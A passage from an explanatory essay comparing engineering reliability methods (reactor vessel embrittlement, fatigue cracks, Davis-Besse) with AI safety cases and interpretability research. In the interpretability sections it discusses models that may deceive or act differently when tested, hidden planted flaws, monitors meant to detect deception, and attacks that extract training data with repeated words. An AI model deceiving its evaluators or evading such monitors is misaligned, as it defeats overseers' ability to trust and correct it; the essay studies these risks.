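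The test data came from the same code as the training data, so good agreement shows that the surrogate matches the code. Engineers still need measurements of real smoke to show that the code is right.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this kind of reasoning to AI in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

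Suppose an AI system controls the water flowing into a tank 2 metres deep. According to the world model, the level rises by at most 1 centimetre a second, and the inlet valve takes 5 seconds to close. The specification is that the tank must not overflow. If the valve starts to close automatically whenever the level reaches 1.9 metres, the water provably rises no higher than 1.95 metres, whatever the AI system does. But if someone installs a bigger pump and the level can rise by 3 centimetres a second, the water could reach 2.05 metres and overflow. The proof would still hold for the tank in the world model, but the model would no longer describe the real tank.

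A reactor licence has a similar structure. The simulation code is the world model, the 2,200 °F limit is part of the specification, and the 59 runs serve as the verifier, though they give a statistical bound instead of a proof. Most of the effort in licensing goes into showing that the code describes the reactor well enough, and a better verifier would not reduce that effort.

Andrew Dickson criticised proposals of this kind on similar grounds. He argued that engineers' predictions about real systems are estimates, not guarantees, and usually rely more on past results than on modelling in advance. The difficulty is greatest for the harms people fear most from AI. To prove that a system will not help cause a pandemic or manipulate voters, an analyst would need adequate models of human bodies and societies, which do not exist.

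Defenders of the proposal reply that every branch of engineering has precise models, built from physics and experiments, and that engineers can justify each layer of a design by the layer below it. They accept that the models must be more accurate against a stronger opponent, since a powerful AI system would look for anything the models left out. One of their examples is Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly reads the same computer memory cells to change the contents of neighbouring cells, which is impossible according to the digital model that programmers use. The proposed remedy is to model the underlying electrical effects formally and prove that the software never triggers them.

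This is a good answer for chips, gears and water tanks. But Rowhammer also supports Dickson's argument, because engineers could model the effect only after someone had discovered it, as with the wind forces at Tacoma Narrows. And no well-tested physics underlies a model of how voters respond to a message. The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow physical tasks. In 2024 the British research agency ARIA started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach. Its intended applications included narrow physical tasks such as balancing an electricity grid.

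Other researchers want provable designs because older industries have firm guarantees. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. It concluded that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of other risks, and that AI needs both. In nuclear power, however, a deterministic guarantee typically means that a calculated value stays below a fixed limit, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the calculation.

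### Simple protective components

In the tank example, the proof depends on the automatic valve and not on the AI system, so a float switch and a valve can protect the tank even if nobody understands the network. Conventional engineers often use this kind of design, as with the small safety kernel that Littlewood suggested for software. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a component a guard and recommend it for AI, because the safety case then needs few or no assumptions about the network.

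A guard needs a safe action to take. Closing a valve or shutting down a reactor usually makes the system safer, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. The guard must also detect when to take the action. A float switch can do this because it directly measures the water level, which is the quantity the safety claim is about.

A self-driving car is much harder to guard. Suppose it is travelling at 25 metres a second, can slow down by 6 metres a second every second, and takes half a second to start braking. Its stopping distance is

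25 × 0.5 + 25² / (2 × 6) ≈ 65 metres,

so a guard could apply the brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 65 metres ahead. An engineer can check this rule completely. But something has to detect the obstacle. Radar can measure the distance to an object without a neural network, but braking hard for every overhead sign or drifting plastic bag would cause accidents of its own. To distinguish these from a pedestrian, the guard would probably need a neural network, and the safety case would again depend on a component that nobody fully understands.

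The guard's network could still add some protection if it failed at different times from the main one. If each missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. If the guard also missed half of the pedestrians that the main network missed, that rate would rise to one in 2,000. Shared failures are likely, since the same adversarial examples can fool networks trained on different images. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing the trust placed in perception by using diverse components, several layers of defence and narrowly defined operating conditions. They also suggest that a guard containing a network could have a simpler guard of its own, with conventionally engineered components as the last line of defence.

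Software agents based on language models raise the same issue. A few lines of ordinary code can stop an agent from spending more than £100 a day, because the amount is a number in the payment request. But stopping it from paying a fraudster requires judging who is asking for the money and why, and the most capable tool for that is another language model.

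## Physics of failure

The float switch and valve that protect a tank from overflowing will eventually corrode, stick or wear out. To predict when, engineers can count how often similar parts have failed or model the physical process that makes them fail. The second approach, called physics of failure, requires more information but can cover a new part or environment that has no failure history.

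### The electronics handbook

The 1965 edition of MIL-HDBK-217, the US military's handbook for predicting the reliability of electronics, gave every single-chip integrated circuit the same failure rate, 0.4 per million hours. That is the rate if 1,000 chips run for 10,000 hours each and four fail. At that rate, a board with 500 chips would fail once every 5,000 hours on average.

Later editions adjusted a base rate for the conditions of use. For one common type of transistor, the formula is

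λ = λ_b π_T π_R π_S π_Q π_E,

where λ_b is the base rate and the other factors allow for temperature, power rating, voltage, quality and environment. Analysts fitted such factors to failure data. The resulting rate does not change with age, so a ten-year-old transistor is supposedly no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. Real parts often fail more at first, because of manufacturing defects, and again when they wear out.

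*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) collects evidence against the handbook's method. When engineers extended a formula for 4K memory chips to 64K chips, it predicted a failure every 13 seconds. In a 1987 test of radios for the US Army, two vendors each predicted 2,000 hours between failures, but one radio achieved 624 hours and the other 51. Another vendor predicted 2,304 hours and achieved 6,903. Across all nine radios, the rank correlation between prediction and result was about 0.54, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. A 2013 survey of US defence systems found that the predicted time between failures was 1.2 to 218 times the demonstrated time. Some civilian equipment lasted up to 12 times longer than predicted, so the method errs in both directions.

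Michael Pecht and Abhijit Dasgupta, engineers at the University of Maryland, were leading advocates of the physics-of-failure approach. Their 1990 paper with colleagues, *The Reliability Physics Approach to Failure Prediction Modeling*, proposed combining physical models of failure with probability distributions. The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) also called the handbook's predictions highly misleading, but its assessment is not independent, since it includes the critique by Pecht's group as an appendix.

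Users valued the handbook's simplicity. It covers many kinds of parts and does not require expertise in how each one fails. One supporter conceded in 1990 that it was never intended to predict reliability in the field. The 1995 revision, *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment*, carries a notice that it is for guidance only. Yet 80 per cent of respondents to a 2008 survey by a US Navy centre still used the handbook. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* lists seven related methods that also remain active.

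The case against a constant failure rate is strong, but modelling how parts wear out would not solve the whole problem. In two surveys that Peter and colleagues cite, parts caused only 22 and 16 per cent of failures in electronic systems. Most of the rest came from causes such as poor design, manufacturing and software. A model of how a capacitor wears out cannot predict a software fault, but a count of failures in service will include the fault if someone records it.

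### What a failure mechanism supplies

*Physics-of-Failure* (Pecht and Dasgupta, 1995) uses the example of conductive filaments in circuit boards. In damp conditions, copper can dissolve from one conductor and grow along the board's glass fibres until it touches another, causing a short circuit. An engineer who knows this can space the conductors further apart or keep moisture out, but could not identify either remedy from a failure rate for the board.

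A complete description of a failure mechanism has five parts:

| | Filament in a circuit board | Fatigue crack in metal | Radiation damage in a reactor vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Copper migrates along glass fibres | Repeated loading extends a flaw | Neutrons knock atoms out of place |
| Driving stress | Voltage, humidity and temperature | Range of stress in each load cycle | Neutron dose |
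| Rate law | Faster with higher voltage and closer conductors | Growth per cycle rises with stress and crack length | Transition temperature rises with dose |
| Measurable precursor | Falling electrical resistance between conductors | Length of the crack | Brittleness of samples kept in the vessel |
| End point | Short circuit | Crack reaches its critical length | Vessel could fracture if cooled under pressure |

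With these five elements, engineers can calculate how long a part should last and check the calculation by measuring the precursor before anything fails.

### Hours in an oven and years in service

Many failure mechanisms involve chemical reactions or moving atoms, which speed up with heat. Under the Arrhenius law, the rate is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin) and E is the activation energy, the barrier that atoms have to cross. A part therefore ages faster in an oven than in service by a factor of

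A = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

Suppose the activation energy E is 0.7 electronvolts, and the part runs at 55 °C (328 K) in service and 125 °C (398 K) in the test oven. The acceleration factor A is then about 78, so 1,000 hours in the oven are equivalent to 78,000 hours in service, or almost nine years. If E is really 0.5 electronvolts, A is only 22, and the same test is equivalent to about two and a half years of service. Engineers can estimate E by running tests at several temperatures and measuring how much the part's life shortens as the temperature rises.

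The calculation is wrong if a different mechanism causes failure in service. Suppose a part has two ways to fail. One has an activation energy of 1.0 electronvolt and causes failure after 1,000 hours at 125 °C. The other has an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts and takes 3,000 hours at the same temperature. In the oven, the part always fails by the first mechanism, so the engineer predicts a life of 57 years at 55 °C. But the second mechanism speeds up much less with heat, so it will cause failure in service after less than eight years.

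An oven can also cause failures that would never happen in service, for example by melting tin-lead solder at 183 °C. It can prevent real failures too. A dry oven drives off the moisture that copper filaments need to grow, and steady heat does not reproduce the repeated warming and cooling that cracks solder joints. Peter and colleagues note that electronics are often more sensitive to these temperature cycles than to steady heat. Engineers therefore need to examine the parts that fail in the oven and check that they failed in the same way as parts from the field.

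### Crack growth and inspection intervals

For a fatigue crack, the usual rate law is the Paris law,

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m,

where a is the crack length, N is the number of load cycles, and C and m are constants that engineers measure on samples of the metal. For the simplest geometry, ΔK = Δσ√(πa), where Δσ is the range of stress in each cycle. The crack speeds up as it grows, because ΔK rises with its length. If m = 3, adding up the growth gives

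N = [2 / (C Δσ³ π^1.5)] × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁)

cycles for a crack to grow from a₀ to a₁.

Suppose C is 10⁻¹¹, with growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m, and the stress cycles between zero and 100 MPa. A crack takes about 880,000 cycles to grow from 1 to 20 mm. The first millimetre of growth takes 38 per cent of those cycles. Raising the stress range by 20 per cent cuts the total to about 510,000 cycles, because the growth rate is proportional to the cube of the stress range.

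If the metal's toughness is 25 MPa√m, the part breaks when the crack reaches 20 mm. If inspectors can reliably find any crack longer than 5 mm, they have about 254,000 cycles to find it as it grows from 5 to 20 mm. Inspecting every 127,000 cycles seems to give them two chances.

But if the stress is 20 per cent higher than expected, the crack grows 1.7 times as fast and the part breaks at 14 mm. The time available falls to 118,000 cycles, so a crack could go from undetectable to fatal between two inspections. With an interval of 85,000 cycles, a third of the original estimate, inspectors would still have at least one chance to find the crack. If the part goes through 20 load cycles per flight, that means an inspection about every 4,200 flights.

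The law in this form does not account for earlier loads, although a single overload can slow a crack's growth for a long time, as probably happened in the Comet test cabin. Constants measured in dry air may also underestimate how fast a crack grows in a part exposed to salt water.

### Embrittlement of reactor vessels

A reactor vessel's steel becomes more brittle over decades, and engineers correct their predictions as it does. Fast neutrons from the core displace atoms in the vessel wall and help copper atoms gather into tiny clusters. These changes make the steel harder to deform, which raises the transition temperature below which it is brittle. A vessel in normal operation is far above this temperature. The main danger is that emergency cooling water could chill the wall while the vessel is still under pressure.

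The NRC's *Radiation Embrittlement of Reactor Vessel Materials* (1988) sets out a standard calculation. Engineers add a predicted shift and a margin to the steel's original transition temperature. The shift is

ΔT = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f),

where f is the dose in units of 10¹⁹ fast neutrons per square centimetre, and CF is a chemistry factor that depends on the steel's copper and nickel content. The formula combines the work of two research groups that analysed samples from power reactors. One group relied more on physical models of the damage than the other, but they reached similar conclusions about its form.

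A weld with 0.20 per cent copper and 0.60 per cent nickel has a chemistry factor (CF) of 89 °C. With only 0.05 per cent copper, the CF would be 38 °C. At a dose of 2 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, the high-copper weld's transition temperature rises by 106 °C. A safety margin is added, equal to twice the combined standard deviation of the original temperature and the shift. If the two standard deviations are 9 and 15.6 °C, the margin is 36 °C. A high-copper weld that started at −20 °C therefore has an adjusted transition temperature of 122 °C. US rules on thermal shock set a screening limit of 132 °C for plates and lengthwise welds.

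Operators check the prediction with samples of the vessel's steel, which they keep in capsules inside the reactor. The capsules usually sit closer to the core than the wall does, so the samples reach a given dose before the wall and give advance warning. Technicians remove a capsule every few years and break the samples to measure the shift.

Once an operator has at least two credible sets of results, it can calculate a chemistry factor for its own vessel. Suppose samples of the high-copper weld shifted by 80 °C at a dose of 0.5 and 115 °C at 1.5. The best-fit chemistry factor is then 102 °C instead of 89 °C, which raises the predicted shift at a dose of 2 from 106 to 121 °C. But because the data come from its own reactor, the operator may halve the standard deviation of the shift, which cuts the margin from 36 to 24 °C. The adjusted transition temperature therefore rises only from 122 to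 125 °C.

The NRC expects the operator to use the adjusted temperature derived from the samples if it is higher than the one from the standard calculation, and lets the operator use either if it is lower. The samples count as credible only if they come from the material most likely to limit the vessel's life, stayed within 14 °C of the wall's temperature, and give results that do not scatter too much.

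These checks have revealed errors in the predictions. The NRC's *Reactor Vessel Structural Integrity, 10 CFR 50.54(f)* reports that samples from the Yankee plant in Massachusetts had shifted by more than the predicted mean plus two standard deviations.

The formula is too optimistic at high doses. Its curve flattens as the dose rises, so doubling the dose from 1 to 2 units raises the predicted shift by 19 per cent, but doubling it from 6 to 12 raises it by only 7 per cent. *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* (Rudland, Hiser and colleagues, 2022), an NRC staff report, found that the formula starts to underpredict embrittlement at about 3 units and that the error becomes statistically significant at 6. The report projected that 60 per cent of US pressurised water reactors would pass 3 units within 80 years of operation, and 25 per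 cent would pass 6.

Many operators had meanwhile postponed testing their remaining capsules, so they had the least data where the formula was least reliable. Rudland and colleagues examined about 200 materials from 21 plants. They estimated that thermal shock would crack through a vessel wall less than once in ten million years of operation, even at the worst of these plants. They also estimated a low risk in routine operation, but were less sure that this estimate held for every plant. The NRC had studied several other newly recognised problems, such as hydrogen cracks and uneven carbon content, but only one at a time. Rudland and colleagues did not expect interactions between these problems to change the overall findings, but warned that they could matter at particular plants.

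### The Davis-Besse vessel head

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a nozzle that carried a control rod through the lid, or head, of the reactor vessel. As they withdrew their machine, the nozzle tipped sideways, although 17 cm of steel should have held it in place. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a cavity of 130 to 190 square centimetres that went through the steel to the vessel's stainless steel lining. Only this lining, about 9.5 mm thick, had been holding back water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC notes that the lining was not meant to bear this load and that its failure would have caused a loss-of-coolant accident.

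The nozzles were made of a nickel alloy that resists corrosion but can crack in hot reactor water. Water leaked through a crack and evaporated, leaving behind boric acid, which operators add to the water to help control the chain reaction. The acid then corroded the ordinary steel around the nozzle.

Engineers knew about both mechanisms and had considered them in combination. In 1993 the industry concluded that inspectors would find any leak long before the corrosion became dangerous, and the NRC agreed. A 1996 industry report estimated that the corrosion would take more than six years to reduce the head's safety margin below the required level.

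This was the same kind of reasoning as for the crack inspections, but the corrosion rate was wrong. Engineers expected the escaping water to flash to steam and leave dry crystals, which corrode steel very slowly. Tests in the early 1990s had shown that wet boric acid near a leaking nozzle could remove about 10 cm of steel a year. At that rate, the acid could go through the head in 20 months, but the plant ran for two years between refuelling shutdowns. The leak could also be too small for the plant's instruments to measure. Some NRC staff knew of the corrosion tests, but most did not.

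The precursor was visible but ambiguous. Boric acid had been building up on the head for years, and the plant's staff blamed leaking joints above it. They kept to this explanation in 1996 and 1998 even though they found few or no leaks in those joints and some of the deposits were rust-coloured. The deposits also hid the nozzles from inspectors. In late 2001, after cracked nozzles had been found at other plants of the same design, the NRC prepared to order a shutdown by the end of December, but then let the plant run until mid-February.

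A US Energy Department summary, *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, describes the discovery as a surprise to the NRC and the industry. The NRC's task force considered the damage preventable, partly because plants had been reporting boric acid corrosion for more than 30 years. In several of those cases, including at least two at Davis-Besse, engineers had found a leak, predicted negligible corrosion and postponed the repair, but the steel corroded much faster than predicted. Counting how often such predictions had failed would have given engineers reason to distrust the next one.

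## Whether interpretability can supply failure mechanisms for neural networks

The engineers at Davis-Besse knew how boric acid corrodes steel but misjudged the rate. For most neural network failures, nobody knows the mechanism. Interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations to explain its behaviour, might identify these mechanisms.

An account of a network's failure would need to include a cause, a measurable precursor and a quantitative law, as a crack-growth model does, to be useful in a safety case. It would also have to predict failures in new cases and come with evidence that nothing else leads to the same failure. Engineers seldom prove that last point even for metals, but they can examine broken parts and count how many broke for some other reason.

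### Features, circuits and interventions

A researcher can record every activation in a network, but the activations are hard to interpret because a single unit often helps to represent several unrelated things. A layer with two units can represent three concepts if they rarely occur together and each has its own direction, such as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.7, −0.7). Activations of (−1.4, −1.4) then represent the third concept at strength 2, although neither unit represents it alone. Researchers call such a direction a feature. To find features in a large model, they often train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set.

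A circuit is a group of features or units that carry out a task together through their connections. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. They traced this by replacing dense parts of the model with sparse, more readable substitutes. The substitutes only approximate the model, so a circuit diagram can leave out some of what the model does.

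A feature that is active during every failure may still be a by-product rather than a cause. To test this, researchers change activations while the network runs and observe the effect on the output. Setting an activation to zero is called ablation, and adding to a feature is called steering. Lindsey and colleagues prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

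Strong interventions can mislead, just as an oven test can if it melts the solder. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes steering a small Google model towards Arabic. The intervention worked at normal strength on a prompt about Jordan but failed at double strength, while on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower it still worked at double strength. At three times normal strength or more, German, Spanish and Polish words started to appear.

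### The repeated-word failure

Some language models cannot keep repeating a word. LLaMA-1, a Meta model, repeated "poem", then switched to an essay about the nineteenth-century United States. After 50 repeats of "as", the open model Pythia-12b produced a passage on 3D printing that closely resembled a page in its training data. Attackers had already used repeated words to extract training text from ChatGPT.

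Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the failure to a normal part of how these models work. In a transformer, each token draws information from itself and earlier tokens, in proportions called attention. The first token usually receives far more attention than its content warrants, which seems to help the model write fluently. In LLaMA-2, this happens as follows:

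1. Parts of the first layer direct each token's attention to tokens other than itself. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which marks it as the first.
2. In the next layer, a couple of "sink neurons" respond to this mark by adding very large values to the token's activations.
3. These large values attract attention in later layers.

When one word is repeated many times in a row, the first layer's output for each repeat is almost the same as for the word on its own, because nearly all the other tokens are copies of it. The sink neurons therefore respond to the repeats as well, and attention concentrates on those repeats.

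Yona and colleagues proved that as the run gets longer, the representation of the last repeat converges to that of the word alone. This happens because the tokens before the run receive a shrinking share of the attention. As a simplified example, suppose there are five such tokens, and each attracts ten times as much attention as one repeat. After n repeats, their share is 50/(50 + n), which is half after 50 repeats but less than 5 per cent after 1,000.

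The proof gives the direction of the effect but not the number of repeats that causes trouble. In experiments, trouble began at about 450 repeats for LLaMA-1, 1,000 for LLaMA-2, 1,200 for a Mistral model and 4,000 for Llama 3. The size of the activations is a good precursor, however, because it grows with the number of repeats until it approaches that of the first token.

Ablating the sink neurons shrank these activations, which is evidence that the neurons cause them. Yona and colleagues also wrote a patch that holds a sink neuron at an ordinary value for every token after the first. The patch stopped the failure in their examples and changed three models' scores on five benchmarks by less than two percentage points. They call the changes negligible, although Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

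The explanation also predicted a new trigger. Different parts of LLaMA-2's first layer handle different groups of tokens, so two different tokens from one group should have the same effect as a repeated one. The pair "Sch" and "Com" produced the abnormally large activations, and a filter for repeated words would miss that pair. But Yona and colleagues confirmed only this precursor to failure and did not measure how often such inputs make the output go wrong.

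Some words, such as "dust", do not activate the sink neurons in LLaMA-2 however often they are repeated. It is also unclear how the failure causes the model to output training text. The patch does not block a possible second route to the failure, because a long enough run of a repeated word still becomes indistinguishable from a single word.

### Invented answers

Hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, matters far more in everyday use. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit that makes it decline to answer by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this circuit, so the model can invent an answer when it recognises a name but lacks the relevant fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write.

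Some of the evidence for this cause comes from interventions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The model normally declined to answer, but when the researchers switched on its features for a known answer, it fairly consistently answered that he played chess.

This gives a cause and a possible precursor, but no formula for how likely an invented answer is at a given level of activation. It also doesn't show what share of hallucinations arise this way. An error in a long summary, for example, may have nothing to do with familiar names. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different mechanism, in which a fast pathway based on word associations conflicts with a slower one that uses context. It reports a correlation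 of −0.86 between the coherence of the slower pathway and the rate of hallucination. The two accounts could each be right about different hallucinations, and a monitor based on only one of them would then miss some.

The method's coverage is also limited. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Anthropic says that even for short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result. Explanations with this coverage are still useful, but they are not enough to certify a neural network.

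### Reading what a model could report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for finding internal states that a model could put into words. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of sensitivities. It measures how each internal activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, and so links patterns of activation to the words they tend to produce (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*).

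Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of patterns the J-space. In their invited commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that it occupies a band of intermediate layers. According to Anthropic, once the pattern for France is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

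The J-space could provide an early sign of deliberate deception. If a pattern meaning "this is a test" became active before a suspiciously good answer, a monitor might detect the pattern even if the answer never mentioned a test. But the lens does not explain any particular failure, and the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including simple recall and grammar. The repeated-word failure starts in the first two layers, so the lens might well miss its cause.

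| Requirement | Repeated words | Invented answers | J-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named cause | Sink neurons respond to repeats as if to a first token | Familiar name suppresses the default refusal | None for a specific failure |
| Measurable precursor | Size of early activations | Familiarity features | Patterns linked to words |
| Quantitative law | A limit, but no threshold | None | None |
| Prediction in new cases | A new trigger, confirmed only in the precursor | Interventions changed answers as expected | Blocking it impaired complex reasoning |
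| Other routes ruled out | No | No | Not applicable |

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network is. They trained 151 very small one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

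The networks gave more attention to larger numbers and copied whatever they attended to. A number received about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the numbers are 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 therefore gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53 per cent, of the attention.

One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues found a shortcut that works for this simple architecture. If a network is right on all the related sequences with at most three different numbers, it is right on the original sequence too. They shortened the proof further by using their explanation to replace parts of the network with simpler approximations:

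| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the three-number shortcut | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the detailed explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, but with cruder bounds on combined terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees get weaker because the explanation leaves out small terms that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. If 10,000 unexplained terms each add or subtract 1 at random, their total is typically about 100, but without further information a proof must allow for 10,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

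The three-number shortcut does not apply to larger models, which have many more layers in which such errors could build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up in practice. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical errors.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their work, is pursuing such arguments. It judges an explanation by how well it predicts a network's accuracy from the weights alone. The center's *AlgZoo* describes a 10-weight network that finds the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. When the numbers are close, its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, so it would be perfect if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. If each pair of numbers is a point on a plane, the network is wrong only in thin wedges with a total angle of about 1/2,048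 of a radian. Dividing by the 2π radians in a full circle gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

This is a quantitative law for a network's failures, but the largest network that the centre more or less fully understands has only 32 weights. In a network with 432 weights, the centre's researchers worked out what five of the 16 hidden units do, but they could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy as efficiently as they could by testing it on random inputs.

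### Estimating rare outputs from the inside

Forecasts of rare behaviour from samples extrapolate from a model's outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) also used the model's internal activations. They tried to estimate the chance that a random input would make a particular token the top choice of a transformer with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, measured with about 4.3 billion samples per setting. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

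One of their methods splits the activations just before the output into two parts that are uncorrelated in the samples, and treats them as independent. It pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial samples. Suppose an output occurs only when both parts take unusual values, each with a chance of one in 1,000. If the parts really are independent, the samples would contain each unusual value about 66 times but probably never both together, and the method would estimate the chance of the output at about one in a million. The method would give about the same estimate if the unusual values always occurred together, although the true chance would then be one in 1,000.

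This method did better than ordinary sampling, but worse than combining the oversampling technique described earlier with a search for inputs that cause the output. Wu and Hilton remain interested in internal methods because a search can fail. For example, finding an input that gives a chosen result from a secure hash function is infeasible, but estimating how often that result occurs is easy because the outputs behave as if they were random. Their experiments covered only single-token outputs and inputs with independently chosen tokens, which are far simpler than a conversation.

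In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, the centre's researchers predict rare outputs without running the network (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). They start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the average of each unit, how the units vary together, and the main departures from a bell curve. For example, if a unit computes max(0, x) and x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

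They tested the method on simple networks with 256 units per layer by predicting how often an output would exceed 3. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30 per cent, using as much computation as running 5,695 ordinary samples. Running those samples instead would almost certainly have produced no outputs above 3.

This is a successful prediction of rare events from a network's weights, but the networks were untrained and had random weights. In networks with eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions of the calculation did worse than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training makes the problem harder because it can make very specific departures from a bell curve important. The centre hopes to track these departures during training but does not yet have a method. The calculation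 also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and there is none for what people type into a chatbot.

### Whether a mechanism survives retraining

Engineers expect the Paris law to keep its form for a new batch of steel, although they may have to measure its constants again. Similarly, the explanation that Gross and colleagues worked out from one of their small networks held for all 151. The factor by which attention grew with each step was mostly between 3.3 and 3.6, about the scatter a materials engineer would expect.

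The evidence is weaker in larger models. Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in all four models they examined closely, but in different places, and the number of repeats needed varied ninefold. The way the first layer marked the first token was specific to LLaMA-2. The four models are not independent tests, because they have similar architectures and three come from Meta. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model, which suggests that the method is not limited to Claude. It does not show that particular readings mean the same thing in every model.

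A developer who relied on a known mechanism would have to find it again and measure its threshold after each training run, much as reactor operators test samples of their own vessel's steel. A patch written for neuron 7890 in LLaMA-2 would not work on Mistral, where the sink neurons are 7310 and 8572. Fine-tuning could also create a new route to the same failure, and checking the old route would not reveal it.

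### Amodei and Nanda on finding deception

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was optimistic about interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted researchers to develop the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, which could reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive. He was willing to bet that they would succeed within five to ten years, but worried that this might be too late if AI advanced quickly. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

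He cited an experiment in which one team trained a model to have a hidden flaw and four other teams tried to find it. Three succeeded, some using interpretability. But those three could also search the training data, while the fourth had access to neither the data nor the model's internals. The experiment therefore does not show how much interpretability contributed.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he wrote that he did not expect current approaches to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. One of his reasons is that researchers can find evidence of a deceptive circuit, but it is extremely hard to prove that they haven't missed one. He still thinks interpretability is worth funding as one of several layers of defence.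 According to a later summary by the interviewer Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead.

Amodei's and Nanda's positions are partly compatible, because a method that found nine in ten hidden flaws could meet Amodei's goal without being reliable enough for Nanda. They disagree more about what interpretability can achieve. Amodei expects it to become a dependable test of a model, while Nanda expects the unexplained part of a model to remain large enough to hide something important. The results so far support Nanda's view, since researchers cannot fully explain even a network with 432 weights, but a better method could change that.

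A safety case could use an imperfect scan if someone knew how often it missed a flaw. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and the scan never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds 90 per cent of flaws, a clean result cuts the chance of a flaw from 10 to 1.1 per cent. If it finds only half, the chance is still 5.3 per cent. Inspectors of metal parts measure their detection rate on specimens with known cracks. AI developers can do the same with flaws they plant, but flaws that arise during ordinary training may be harder to find.

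## What regulators and AI developers now accept as evidence

Regulators already have to decide whether to allow trained networks in aircraft, drug trials and nuclear plants, before interpretability research can explain how these networks fail. For these narrow uses, they mostly ask for a precise statement of what the network is for, data that cover that use, and some other protection in case it fails. Developers of general-purpose models cannot describe the use as precisely, so they rely on tests, monitoring and the judgement of their own staff.

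### A declared operating domain for aircraft

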